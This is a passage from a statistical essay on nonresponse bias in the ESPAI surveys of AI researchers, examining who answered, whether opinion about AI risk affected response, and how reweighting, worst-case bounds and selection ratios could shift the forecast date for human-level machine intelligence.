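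| | Respondents (524) | Nonrespondents (446) | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% | Yes |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% | No |
| Current doctoral students | 33% | 20% | Yes |
| Average h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 | Yes |
| Men | 91% | 89% | No |
| First degree in Asia | 39% | 43% | No |

The h-index measures how much a person has published and how often others cite that work. A researcher with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers with at least 14 citations each.

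Given these shares and the survey's overall response rate of 20%, about 29% of doctoral students answered, compared with 17% of everyone else. In a regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant, only a low h-index and an academic job were still associated with responding. Being a student made no clear difference by itself, presumably because students nearly always have a low h-index and work at a university.

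The two rows on employers show that academics were overrepresented but industry staff were not underrepresented, which is possible because many people worked in both sectors. The two shares add up to 115% among respondents, so at least 15% of them worked in both, compared with at least 4% of nonrespondents. People with no academic post made up 20% of respondents and 32% of nonrespondents. The survey therefore reached company researchers, but disproportionately those who also had a university post.

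In *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) used the same survey to study where AI researchers want to live and work. They write that surveys of this workforce appear to commonly overrepresent academics.

### The 2023 comparison

For ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. The largest difference was in employment. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about a tenth of either group. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the rate for everyone invited, and people in Asia at 84% of that rate.

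The tilt towards junior researchers may arise partly because senior experts are busier and $50 is worth less to them, a concern AI Impacts mentions. Some of the industry gap may come from failed contact, because a researcher who has moved to a company and no longer reads their old university email counts as an industry nonrespondent.

### Two ways to describe one gap

The 2023 figures are given in two measures in the same paragraph: "61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents" compares two shares, while "69% as likely to respond as the base rate" compares two response rates.

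A hypothetical survey shows how to convert one into the other. The organiser invites 1,000 people and 150 answer. Of the 850 nonrespondents, 30%, or 255 people, work in industry. If industry staff are 61% as common among respondents, they make up 18.3% of the 150, or about 27 people. So about 27 of about 282 industry staff answered, a response rate of 9.7%, which is about 65% of the overall 15%.

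The 30% was an arbitrary choice, and any other share would give the same 65%. Write *k* for the group's share among respondents divided by its share among nonrespondents, and *r* for the overall response rate. Then

**group's response rate ÷ overall response rate = *k* ÷ (*r* × *k* + 1 − *r*)**

With *k* = 0.61 and *r* = 0.15, this is 0.61 ÷ 0.9415, or 0.65. The table puts all four groups on both measures.

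| Group | Share among respondents relative to share among nonrespondents | Response rate relative to the base rate | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry staff | 61% (published) | 65% | about 10% |
| Women | 66% (published) | 70% | about 10% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 65% | 69% (published) | about 10% |
| People in Asia | 82% | 84% (published) | about 13% |

AI Impacts mixes up the two measures in its own summaries of the survey. Its FAQ says that women took part at around 66% of the base rate, but 66% is the paper's figure for how common women were among respondents relative to nonrespondents. The correct figure is about 70%. The error is small because the two measures are close when few people respond. At a 50% response rate, a group that was 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents would have responded at 76% of the base rate.

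The FAQ also applies the 84% to people who did their undergraduate study in Asia, whereas the paper applies it to "people in Asia". These groups differ because many researchers who studied in Asia now work elsewhere. This discrepancy matters more, because HLMI forecasts differ by the region where people studied.

A third measure compares industry staff with everyone else. In the example, 123 of the 718 people outside industry answered, or 17%, so they were almost 1.8 times as likely to respond as industry staff. Unlike the other two measures, this ratio depends on the size of the group. If industry staff made up 15% of nonrespondents instead of 30%, it would be about 1.6.

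### Are the differences small?

The 2016 team called the differences between respondents and nonrespondents "small". Both papers on the 2019 survey report no "concerning levels" of response bias, and according to the abstract of the 2023 paper, "most groups responded at similar rates".

These verdicts can't mean that the differences are due to chance. Of the twelve comparisons in 2016, those for years in the field, the logarithm of citations and the share of men would all remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. In 2019, four of the nineteen remained significant. The 2023 paper's account gives no p-values, but if industry staff were at least a fifth of nonrespondents, chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as the one it reports. The gap for women is borderline, because a sample of 369 respondents would contain only about 25 women.

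Calling the differences "small" is fairer as a description of how much the groups overlap. The 2016 gap in years in the field was a little under 0.3 standard deviations, and the 2019 gap in h-index was a little over 0.3. Statisticians usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. A randomly chosen nonrespondent in 2016 would have had a longer career than a randomly chosen respondent roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

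In 2023, industry staff, women and highly cited authors each responded at only 65% to 70% of the base rate. The abstract's phrase "similar rates" is too generous a description of gaps that large.

The best evidence that respondents really differ from nonrespondents is that a difference in the same direction appears repeatedly. The next table gives each figure for respondents as a percentage of the figure for nonrespondents, so 100% means no difference.

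| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of citations | 61% (average citations) | 73% (average h-index) | 65% (share with 1,000 or more citations) |
| Share outside academia | Not compared | 63% | 61% (share in industry) |
| Share of women | 54% | About 80% | 66% |
| Share from Asia | 89% (first degree) | 91% (first degree) | 82% (region as the paper describes it) |

Less-cited researchers were overrepresented in all three surveys, and academics were overrepresented in both surveys that compared employers. The 63% and 61% figures are close partly by luck, since the 2019 figure covers everyone without an academic post, including people who did not work in industry. But different teams ran the 2019 and 2023 surveys and got almost the same result.

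Researchers from Asia were also slightly underrepresented in all three surveys. Neither the 2016 gap nor the 2019 gap was statistically significant on its own, but three gaps in the same direction are harder to dismiss.

People who answer these surveys are more likely to be junior, academic and male than the invited group as a whole. Author lists already include many students, and nonresponse increases their share. The median career length among respondents in 2016 was six years. Respondents still included many highly cited researchers and came from 43 of the 52 countries represented in the comparison. But one in three respondents in 2019 was still working towards a doctorate, so the term "AI experts" somewhat overstates the group's expertise.

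### Which differences could change the forecast

Unequal response rates between groups bias the forecast only if the groups also give different answers. For example, if junior and senior researchers expect HLMI at the same time, a sample with too many juniors gives the same date as a balanced one.

Seniority seems to be one of these harmless traits. In a regression, the 2016 team found that neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's HLMI forecast. The 2019 team found no significant effect of citations, years since the first degree or working in academia. Citations and time in the field made no clear difference in 2023 either.

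A result that isn't significant doesn't rule out a real effect, so the possible size of the effect matters. In 2016, each extra standard deviation of seniority was associated with an expected wait for HLMI about 10% longer, with a margin of error from 15% shorter to roughly 40% longer. Nonrespondents were only about 0.3 standard deviations more senior than respondents, so even if the true figure were 40%, their seniority would have made their expected wait only about 10% longer.

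Region of study does predict the forecast. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those with one from North America put the same chance at 74 years. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents did.

The 2019 survey provides weaker evidence of the same pattern. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that people who had studied in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. That figure seems to come from reading a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage, and the correct figure is nearer 40%. The paper also includes a request that anyone citing the result mention that it would not be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

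Response rates therefore differ most on traits that have little visible connection with the forecast date, and differ fairly little on the trait with the clearest connection. This supports the organisers' reassuring verdicts better than the size of the differences does. As AI Impacts points out, too few respondents had studied in Asia, so correcting for region would make the forecast date earlier. This remaining bias is the opposite of the one people usually suspect, which is that these surveys attract people who think AI is coming soon.

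An imbalance in the sample that is harmless for one question can still distort the results of another. Women in the 2023 survey generally expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, good or bad, so underrepresenting them slightly exaggerates the probability of both extremes. The 2019 sample may be less suitable for studying migration than for forecasting. Zwetsloot and colleagues asked researchers which countries they might move to within three years, and doctoral students are probably more willing to move than professors because they will soon be looking for jobs.

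### Opinions that the comparison cannot see

Respondents can match nonrespondents on every public fact and still hold different opinions. Suppose an organiser invites 500 students and 500 professors. Half of each group are enthusiasts, who on average give HLMI a 60% chance by some fixed year, and the other half give it 40%. If 30% of the enthusiasts answer and 10% of the others, the organiser receives 100 replies from students and 100 from professors, so the sample matches the list on seniority. But 150 of the 200 respondents are enthusiasts, so the replies average 55%, compared with 50% for everyone invited.

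The 2016 team wrote that it could rule out a large bias only from the traits it had measured. Grace and colleagues measured a similar set of traits in 2023, so finding no difference between respondents and nonrespondents would not have ruled out a large bias from other traits either.

The organisers could have looked up traits more closely related to opinion, such as research area, which can be found from a person's published papers. Someone who builds language models may well expect faster progress than someone who proves theorems about older methods. None of the three teams reported comparing respondents and nonrespondents by research area, although all of them had drawn their lists from papers.

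Another weakness of the 2019 comparison is that it covers everyone who answered any part of the survey, while only 296 of the 524 respondents gave usable forecasts. Some of the others may have skipped the forecasting questions because they found such forecasts pointless, so those who gave forecasts could be less typical than the table suggests.

In one case, organisers did know what some nonrespondents thought. The 2019 team recontacted the respondents of ESPAI 2016. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave HLMI forecasts that the team could match with their earlier ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* lists the 2016 forecasts of these 49 people and of the whole 2016 sample, both recalculated by the same method. In 2016, the 49 gave HLMI a 31% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2062. The whole sample gave it a 38% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2058.

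People who answered a second time had therefore given slightly later forecasts the first time. With only 49 people, a gap of 7 or 8 points could be due to chance. Region may also explain part of it, since 14% of those who replied in 2019 had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. Still, this comparison uses the forecasts themselves rather than traits that may not predict them. Any organiser who surveys earlier respondents again can make the same comparison without looking anyone up, because they already have the earlier forecasts of both those who reply and those who don't.

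## Testing whether people with strong views answer more often

Public records can't show whether people's opinions about AI affect who answers, so ESPAI's organisers have also used indirect tests. Most of these concern the danger of AI rather than the date of HLMI.

### The objection

The dispute became public in January 2024, after headlines reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. A commenter called lilly, who has run surveys, argued under the post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have given lower probabilities if they had. Nobody can rule this out, because 85% of the people contacted didn't respond. A computer science professor sympathetic to worries about AI had told lilly that the results didn't match what friends and colleagues in the field said. lilly also pointed out that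 medical journals such as *JAMA* ask for response rates above 60%.

The same reasoning applies to people who are excited about AI. Other researchers may stay away because they object to the survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes three critics from the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to being told to assume that HLMI will eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she generally does when strangers email to ask for more work.

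Only Dietterich declined to take part because of his views. Van Erven had objections, but his answers are in the data, and Mitchell's reason has little to do with AI. Three people chosen by a journalist can't show how common each reaction is, but Dietterich's refusal shows that some researchers decline because of their opinions.

Distrust of the sponsor could have the same effect. Some of AI Impacts' money has come from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on the dangers of AI. A researcher who dislikes the movement might delete the email for that reason alone. Katja Grace told Scientific American that beliefs within AI Impacts are more varied than people think, but a recipient who already distrusted the group would have no reason to find this out.

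### How large would the effect have to be?

Grace replied to lilly that the invitation hadn't revealed the topic that specifically, and asked why lilly's impression of the field should be less biased than a survey. The question is fair, because the friends and colleagues a professor talks to are also a selected group, and a much smaller one.

Roughly 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calculated that for the true figure to be 20%, concerned researchers would have to be about three times as likely to answer as everyone else. Christiano found this implausible for a survey described as being about progress in AI, and would have been surprised even by a factor of two. The largest differences in response rates between demographic groups were around a factor of 1.5, so Christiano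 guessed that the true figure might be 30% or 50%.

Part of this argument rests on what statisticians call the piranha problem. Many things might influence whether a person answers an email, but they can't all have large, independent effects, because together they would explain more than all of the variation in who answers. A claim that one of them doubles the response rate therefore needs good evidence.

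Christiano's figure of 1.5 is a little low, however. Authors outside industry were probably 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely to respond as those in it, and the invitation didn't mention employers either, so a large difference can arise without an obvious cue. Dead company or university addresses may explain some of that gap, but they are less likely to explain a gap between worried and unworried researchers. A factor of three still seems too high, but a factor close to two is possible.

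### How much respondents had thought about the subject

The 2023 survey asked people how much they had previously thought about when HLMI would arrive and about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The highest of the five options was "a great deal", with the example "This has been a particular interest of mine". Only 7.6% chose it for the timing of HLMI and 10.3% for social impacts. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that few respondents treat the future of AI as an ideological issue.

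This keenest group is small, which limits how much it can have moved an average. If the 7.6% had given HLMI by 2047 a probability 20 points higher than everyone else did, removing them all would lower the average by only 1.5 points and move the headline date by less than a year.

But the figures don't show whether keen people answered more often, because nobody knows how common they are among nonrespondents. The top option is also a strict measure. The next one down, "a lot", had the example "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic", which describes many of the people lilly was worried about. Grace and colleagues count 1,113 respondents, or 40% of the sample, who chose one of the top two options for social impacts. The group with views of their own is therefore about four times as large as the 10.3% figure suggests.

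AI Impacts has a better argument, based on respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about social impacts. These people are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey because of the topic, and probably hadn't heard of the organisers. Their median estimate for the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People with a special interest in AI risk therefore can't be the reason the median is as high as 5%.

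This test removes enthusiasts from the sample but doesn't account for sceptics who never answered. A researcher who considers talk of extinction absurd has probably not thought about it much, and might well delete the survey invitation. If many did so, the answers of the "little thought" group would be too high as well.

The survey's other results on amount of thought are harder to interpret. The table combines several that Grace and colleagues report for 2023.

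| | Thought little or very little (621 people) | Thought a lot or a great deal (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance | 34% | 71% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Share giving an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance | 68% | 41% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 9% |

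The top row appears to strongly support the critics. If people who have thought a lot about AI are twice as likely to see a serious danger, and are also more likely to answer, the survey will overstate how many researchers are worried.

However, the top two rows can't both be right. If 71% of a group gave a chance above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, but the published median is 5%. The 71% also conflicts with the results for the whole sample. Together, the two groups would contain about 1,000 people who gave more than 10%, but only about 1,030 of the 2,704 people who answered the question gave 10% or more. That would leave almost nobody who gave 10% or more among the roughly 970 people who had thought a moderate amount.

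The figures for extremely good outcomes conflict with their medians in the same way. Three of the four percentages would fit if they gave the share of people who answered 10% or less, so the figures may be mislabelled. The contrast between 71% and 34% is not safe to quote until someone recalculates it from the public anonymised answers.

The bottom row is more believable, and it suggests a smaller difference. People who had thought more gave a median of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Even this difference is hard to interpret because, as Grace and colleagues say, thinking about a topic may improve people's predictions, but worried people may also choose to think about it more.

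### Why the median moves less than the percentages

The median of 5% is less sensitive to who answers than the share of respondents above a given threshold. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About a fifth therefore gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and the median falls among them. Adding or removing a few worried respondents would leave the median at 5% but change the 38% figure.

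This protection has limits. Suppose exactly half the people on the list would give at least 5%, so that any smaller share would put the true median below 5%. If 17.3% of the more worried half answer and 12.7% of the less worried half, the overall response rate is 15% and 58% of respondents give at least 5%, as in 2023. The two halves differ less in their willingness to answer than industry and academia do. The true median might then be 3% or 4%, which would make the headline wrong without changing its meaning much.

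The median is more sensitive to who responded for one of the extinction questions, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI. The median answer was 10%, and 51% of respondents gave at least that much, so a very slight excess of worried respondents would be enough to explain why the median is 10% rather than lower.

### A self-selected audience that would pass the same test

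A study of a public lecture shows why similar answers from people with different levels of interest don't rule out self-selection. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the talk.

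The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their opinions were far from typical. Before the talk, their median answer to a question adapted from ESPAI was a 40–60% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in 2023. Of the audience, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey, as did 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll.

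Factors other than self-selection could also have contributed to these gaps. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. They also offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and AI had advanced a great deal since the earlier surveys. But these differences alone seem unlikely to explain the gap between 5% and about 50%.

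How much people had previously heard about the subject made no significant difference to their estimates before the talk. An organiser who applied AI Impacts' test to this audience would have looked at the people who knew little about AI risk, found that they gave much the same answers as everyone else, and concluded that enthusiasts weren't driving the result. Yet the whole audience was self-selected, including the newcomers. (Only 16 of the 89 people in the analysis had heard little or nothing beforehand, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.)

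The lecture's first survey would also have met the medical journals' standard for response rates, since 129 of the roughly 180 attendees (72%) completed it. But that rate doesn't account for the selection that occurred earlier, when people decided whether to come.

ESPAI is much less exposed to this problem because its organisers wrote to everyone on a list, offered money and kept the invitation vague.

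### The survey's reputation

If the survey's reputation attracted worried researchers, those most likely to recognise its organisers should give higher estimates of risk. AI Impacts suggests that people who studied in the United States would recognise the organisers more often than those who studied in Europe or Asia. The median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% among respondents who had studied in North America and in Europe, and 10% among those who had studied in Asia. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because opinions may differ between regions for many other reasons.

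The 2016 survey is better evidence. Few people had heard of AI Impacts then, and a larger share of those invited took part, but the median respondent already gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so fame can't have produced that result. The 2023 survey added four venues, which brought in many people who had never received an ESPAI invitation, and the median stayed the same.

AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, since they often know about the survey and like it. It argues that there are too few of them to matter, and that they would nearly all fall within the 10.3% who had given social impacts a great deal of thought. Joshua Blake, a commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, regretted that the organisers hadn't asked how much work respondents had done on AI safety, which would have given a direct count.

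### People who quit and people who explained why

AI Impacts also argues from the completion rate. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. If the prospect of questions about extinction had kept many people from taking part, many others should have quit when they saw those questions. Very few did, so it would be surprising if many people had declined in advance for that reason.

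The argument is somewhat persuasive, but quitting a survey is a different decision from ignoring an email. Someone who has spent ten minutes on the questions and been offered $50 has good reason to finish, even if they find some of the questions silly, while deleting an invitation takes only a second. Van Erven disliked the survey enough to criticise it in public, but still took part.

AI Impacts makes this argument about the 2023 survey, but the 2022 survey is less reassuring. About a quarter of the 2022 respondents never answered the question about how good or bad HLMI would be. Among those who did, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% in 2023. The difference could be explained by unworried people being more likely to quit in 2022, although the venues and the news also changed between the two years. In the most extreme case, where everyone who didn't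 answer would have given less than 10%, the 2022 figure would fall to 36%.

In 2024 the organisers included a link in the emails so that anyone who didn't want to take part could quickly say why. Tens of thousands of people could have used it, and 12 did. Two of them gave reasons connected with their views, among other motives. Between them, they feared that such research would help campaigns to slow down AI, and that long-term risks would get attention at the expense of "systemic problems".

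AI Impacts thinks this tiny poll could mean that about 10% of nonrespondents refuse because of their opinions, though it considers even that unlikely. It also expects the effect on the results to be small, which the arithmetic supports. With a 15% response rate, 10% of nonrespondents is 8.5% of the list. If all of these people would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and the other nonrespondents think like the respondents, the share giving that outcome at least a 10% chance falls only from 38% to 35%, and the median stays at 5%.

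However, two out of 12 is 17%, not 10%. At 17%, the share falls to 33% and the median to just below 5%. Twelve people are also far too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of nonrespondents, the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 48%.

The people who explained why they refused weren't a random sample. Only someone with a reason to explain would bother to follow the link, so their answers probably exaggerate how often people refused because of their opinions. But as AI Impacts points out, a person who says they don't have time might have found it if they had been more worried about AI. Both of the refusals tied to opinion came from people who thought that such surveys help draw too much attention to long-term risk, and so did Dietterich's. The few known cases therefore support the critics about the direction of the bias, but they are almost no help in estimating its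 size.

### Do the same tests apply to arrival dates?

Most of this evidence concerns danger, and none of it necessarily applies to forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. How soon a researcher expects HLMI doesn't determine whether they welcome or dread it. A survey that attracted worried people could therefore overstate the risk but still be about right on the date.

Grace and colleagues broke down their HLMI forecasts by region of study, citations and time in the field. They also asked how much thought people had given to the HLMI question, but they didn't publish a breakdown by those answers, and AI Impacts' page of results for 2023 doesn't include one either. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) went back to the timing data, but to study how to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

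Anyone could make the missing comparison with the public data. If everyone who gave an HLMI forecast also answered the question about thought, and 7.6% of them chose "a great deal", that group would contain about 130 people. Their average probability for 2047 would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the comparison could detect a gap of more than about three years in the forecast date. If people who had barely thought about the topic gave the same date as those with a particular interest in it, enthusiasm for the topic would be a less likely source of bias, but this wouldn't prove that the sample was typical, as the Harvard audience shows.

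The organisers also asked 671 respondents how far their own views on the timing of HLMI differed from those of a typical colleague in the field. Only a tenth answered "a lot", while 46% chose "a moderate amount" and the other 44% "not much". If the sample were full of people with extreme forecasts, more of them might have said "a lot". But people often overestimate how many others share their opinions, and the question didn't ask whether respondents expected HLMI earlier or later than their colleagues.

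The direction of any bias in the date is also uncertain. Enthusiasts who expect HLMI soon may be more likely to answer, and sceptics like Dietterich, who doubt that it will inevitably be built, may be more likely to refuse. Either tendency would make the published date too early. (Sceptics who took part could answer "never" to the timing question, which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years.) But the small group who answered in both 2016 and 2019 had originally given slightly later forecasts than average, which suggests that the published date may be too late.

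### Tests that the organisers could still run

Researchers often check for nonresponse bias by comparing people who answer at once with people who answer only after several reminders. The late group would not have answered without the reminders, so their opinions offer a clue to those of people who never replied. For example, if early respondents gave HLMI by 2047 an average chance of 52% and late respondents gave it 47%, the average among nonrespondents might well be lower still.

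The 2023 survey was well suited to comparing early and late respondents, because the organisers sent several reminders and survey software normally records when each person starts. If half of the 1,714 HLMI forecasts came in early and half late, the margin of error for the difference between the two halves would be about 3 points. The 2022 survey would also have worked, since about half of its respondents answered only after a reminder. Grace and colleagues don't mention such a comparison for either year when they review the evidence on participation, and nobody appears to have published one.

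Late respondents are an imperfect proxy for people who never answer, because many of them were probably just busy, whereas some nonrespondents chose to refuse. A clear difference between early and late answers would be a warning sign of nonresponse bias, but finding no difference would mainly show that busy people have similar views to those who answered early.

Another possible test uses opinions that researchers have already made public. In the months before the 2023 survey, many people in the field signed at least one of two open letters. One called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the other said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The organisers knew who was on their list and who had answered, so they could check whether signatories were more likely to take part. If 400 people on the list had signed, about 60 would have responded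 at the overall rate of 15%. A count of 120 would mean that signatories were twice as likely to respond as the average person on the list.

This test would measure self-selection by opinion without relying on what respondents say about themselves. It would probably overstate the effect for people with milder worries, because signatories are unusually willing to speak up. No equally convenient list exists of researchers who think the danger is exaggerated, so the test would be better at detecting an excess of worried people than a shortage of sceptics.

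The organisers could also have used the 2024 emails to ask people who declined for a forecast as well as a reason. A single question, such as the chance of HLMI by 2047, takes a few seconds to answer. If they had sent it to 500 randomly chosen nonrespondents and a fifth had replied, they would have had 100 forecasts, with a margin of error of about 6 points. That is too imprecise to detect a difference of a few points, but it would have shown whether the majority who did not answer the full survey had very different forecasts from those who did.

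## Calculating how far nonresponse could move the result

Nobody has measured how far nonrespondents' HLMI forecasts differ from respondents', but an organiser can calculate how much the result would move under various assumptions. Reweighting assumes that nonrespondents think like respondents with the same background, and it gives a small, precise correction. Worst-case bounds assume nothing about nonrespondents and give a very wide range. Between these extremes, the organiser can guess how strongly opinion affects responding, expressed as a ratio or a correlation, and calculate how far the result would move.

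### Reweighting by region

Reweighting counts some answers more and others less so that the respondents match everyone invited on known characteristics. If 36% of the people invited but only 30% of the respondents are from one region, each answer from that region counts 36 ÷ 30 = 1.2 times.

Region of study is the obvious trait to correct for because it predicts a respondent's forecast. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues report the share of respondents from each region, and the same shares for a sample of nonrespondents. The response rate was 21.5%, so weighting the respondents' shares by 0.215 and the nonrespondents' by 0.785 gives the shares for everyone invited. The table leaves out people whose region is unknown.

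| Region of first degree | Years until HLMI | Share of respondents | Share of everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30 | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| Europe | about 50 | 29.6% | 27.5% |
| North America | 74 | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Middle East and other | about 24 | 9.4% | 8.8% |

The two approximate figures come from the paper's regression. In it, Europeans expected to wait about 68% longer than researchers from Asia did, and researchers from the remaining regions expected a wait a fifth to a quarter shorter.

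The average wait is 47.6 years when weighted by the respondents' shares and 46.3 years when weighted by the shares of everyone invited, a correction of about 1.3 years. The European figure is the least certain, but any value from 40 to 60 years gives a correction of 1.0 to 1.4 years. The correction is small despite the 44-year gap between Asia and North America because it moves less than 5% of the total weight towards Asia.

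The 2023 survey gives a similar result. Of the 1,609 people in Grace and colleagues' regional comparison of HLMI forecasts, 624 (39%) had studied in Asia. If such people responded at 84% of the overall rate, they made up 39 ÷ 0.84 = 46% of the people invited. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so moving 7% of the weight to them makes the average about 0.8 years earlier. The headline date would change from 2047 to 2046. (This treats people in Asia and people who studied there as one group.)

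A similar calculation for company staff requires a guess, because their forecast date for HLMI is unpublished. If 20% of respondents worked in industry and industry staff responded at 65% of the overall rate, they would make up 31% of the people invited. Even if they expected HLMI ten years earlier or later than other researchers, reweighting would move the overall date by only about a year.

Joshua Blake asked for this kind of weighting in the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* and guessed that it would have only small effects. His guess looks right for the HLMI date.

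However, reweighting assumes that respondents and nonrespondents from the same region hold the same views. The small correction therefore shows that differences in response rates between regions cause little bias, but it doesn't measure the bias that arises if researchers' opinions affect whether they respond.

### The worst case

The economist Charles Manski is known for calculating what researchers can conclude from data without assuming anything about the missing answers. Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey responded, and 47% of them think HLMI is more likely than not by some fixed year. Of every 100 people invited, 15 answered, and about 7 of those 15 hold this view. The true share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from about 7%, if none of the 85 nonrespondents hold the view, to about 92%, if they all do.

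The gap between these bounds is always equal to the nonresponse rate, here 85 percentage points, however many people the organiser invites.

At this response rate, the respondents' answers put no bounds on the median for everyone invited. If all 85 nonrespondents expected HLMI next year, that median would be next year, and if they all answered "never", it would be never. Respondents' answers limit the median only when more than half of the people invited reply. Even at the 60% response rate that some medical journals ask for, the true median could lie anywhere from the respondents' 17th percentile to their 83rd.

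The curve behind the 2047 forecast averages probabilities, which can't go below 0% or above 100%. The average for 2047 is 50% among respondents, so it must lie between 7.5% and 92.5% for everyone invited. But the year in which the curve reaches 50% is still unbounded, because if every nonrespondent gave HLMI a 0% chance in every year, the average could never rise above 15%.

These extremes are implausible because they would require about 15,700 researchers to agree perfectly on a question that divides the respondents. Worst-case bounds are more useful when few answers are missing. AI Impacts applies them to people who dropped out of the 2023 survey or skipped questions about extinction. If the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample, the true median would be at about the 47.5th percentile of the published answers. If the least worried 5% of those who remained had also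 skipped the question, it would be at about the 45th. The answer at both percentiles is 5%, the same as the published median, so these missing answers can't explain that median. The same reasoning fails for the 85% who never responded, because there are too many of them.

### When people with one view answer more often

A less extreme approach is to ask how much likelier people with one view are to respond than people without it. This number is the selection ratio, *k*. If a true share *p* of the people invited hold the view, the odds of finding it among respondents are *k* times the odds among everyone invited:

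**s ÷ (1 − s) = k × p ÷ (1 − p)**

Here *s* is the share of respondents who hold the view. Solving for *p* gives

**p = s ÷ (s + k × (1 − s))**

The table applies this to the 47% in the earlier example. The last two columns give the response rates that each value of *k* implies when 15% of people respond overall.

| Selection ratio *k* | True share | Response rate of people with the view | Response rate of everyone else |
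|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.2 | 42% | 17% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 19% | 13% |
| 2 | 31% | 23% | 11% |
| 3 | 23% | 31% | 10% |

The overall response rate doesn't appear in the formula, so a ratio of 1.5 shifts the result by the same amount whether 15% or 50% of people respond. But a high response rate limits how large the ratio can be. If 80% of people had responded and 47% of respondents held the view, *k* could not exceed about 1.47, because at that point everyone with the view would have answered.

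Paul Christiano's rough figures for the danger of AI also match the formula. Suppose 40% of respondents give at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If worried people are 1.5 times as likely to answer as others, the true share is 31%. If they are less likely to answer by the same ratio, it is 50%. For the true share to be 20%, worried people would have to be about 2.7 times as likely to answer.

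Suppose people whose forecasts are earlier than the true median respond twice as often as people whose forecasts are later. Each group is half of the people invited, so the early group supplies two-thirds of the respondents. The true median is therefore at the respondents' 67th percentile, the date that about 67% of their forecasts precede. If the early group responds *k* times as often, a fraction *k* ÷ (1 + *k*) of respondents' forecasts are earlier than the true median.

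Adamczewski lists percentiles for the answers of 2023 respondents who were asked how many years it would take until HLMI was 50% likely. The 15th percentile was 7 years, the median 20 and the 85th percentile 50. Interpolating between these gives the dates in the next table. The ranges allow for different methods of interpolation.

| Who answers more often | Position of the true median among respondents | True median date |
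|---|---|---|
| Late forecasters, 2 times | 33rd percentile | 2035–2037 |
| Late forecasters, 1.5 times | 40th percentile | 2038–2039 |
| Neither | 50th percentile | 2043 |
| Early forecasters, 1.5 times | 60th percentile | 2048–2052 |
| Early forecasters, 2 times | 67th percentile | 2052–2057 |

Since people tend to answer in round numbers, the exact 67th percentile is probably 30 or 35 years, which the public data would settle.

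The other half of the sample gave probabilities for fixed horizons. Their median probability of HLMI within 40 years, by 2063, was 50%, and the 15th percentile was 10%. If early forecasters responded twice as often as late ones, the true median probability would be the respondents' 33rd percentile, or a little over 30%. The year by which HLMI had a 50% chance would then be later than 2063, but the survey didn't ask about any later year, so we can't tell from these answers how much later.

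### Why 2047 needs a separate calculation

The 2047 date comes from averaging the respondents' probability curves, so it is not a percentile of their individual answers. To correct it for nonresponse, an organiser has to know not only how many early and late forecasters there are but also how high each group's curves are.

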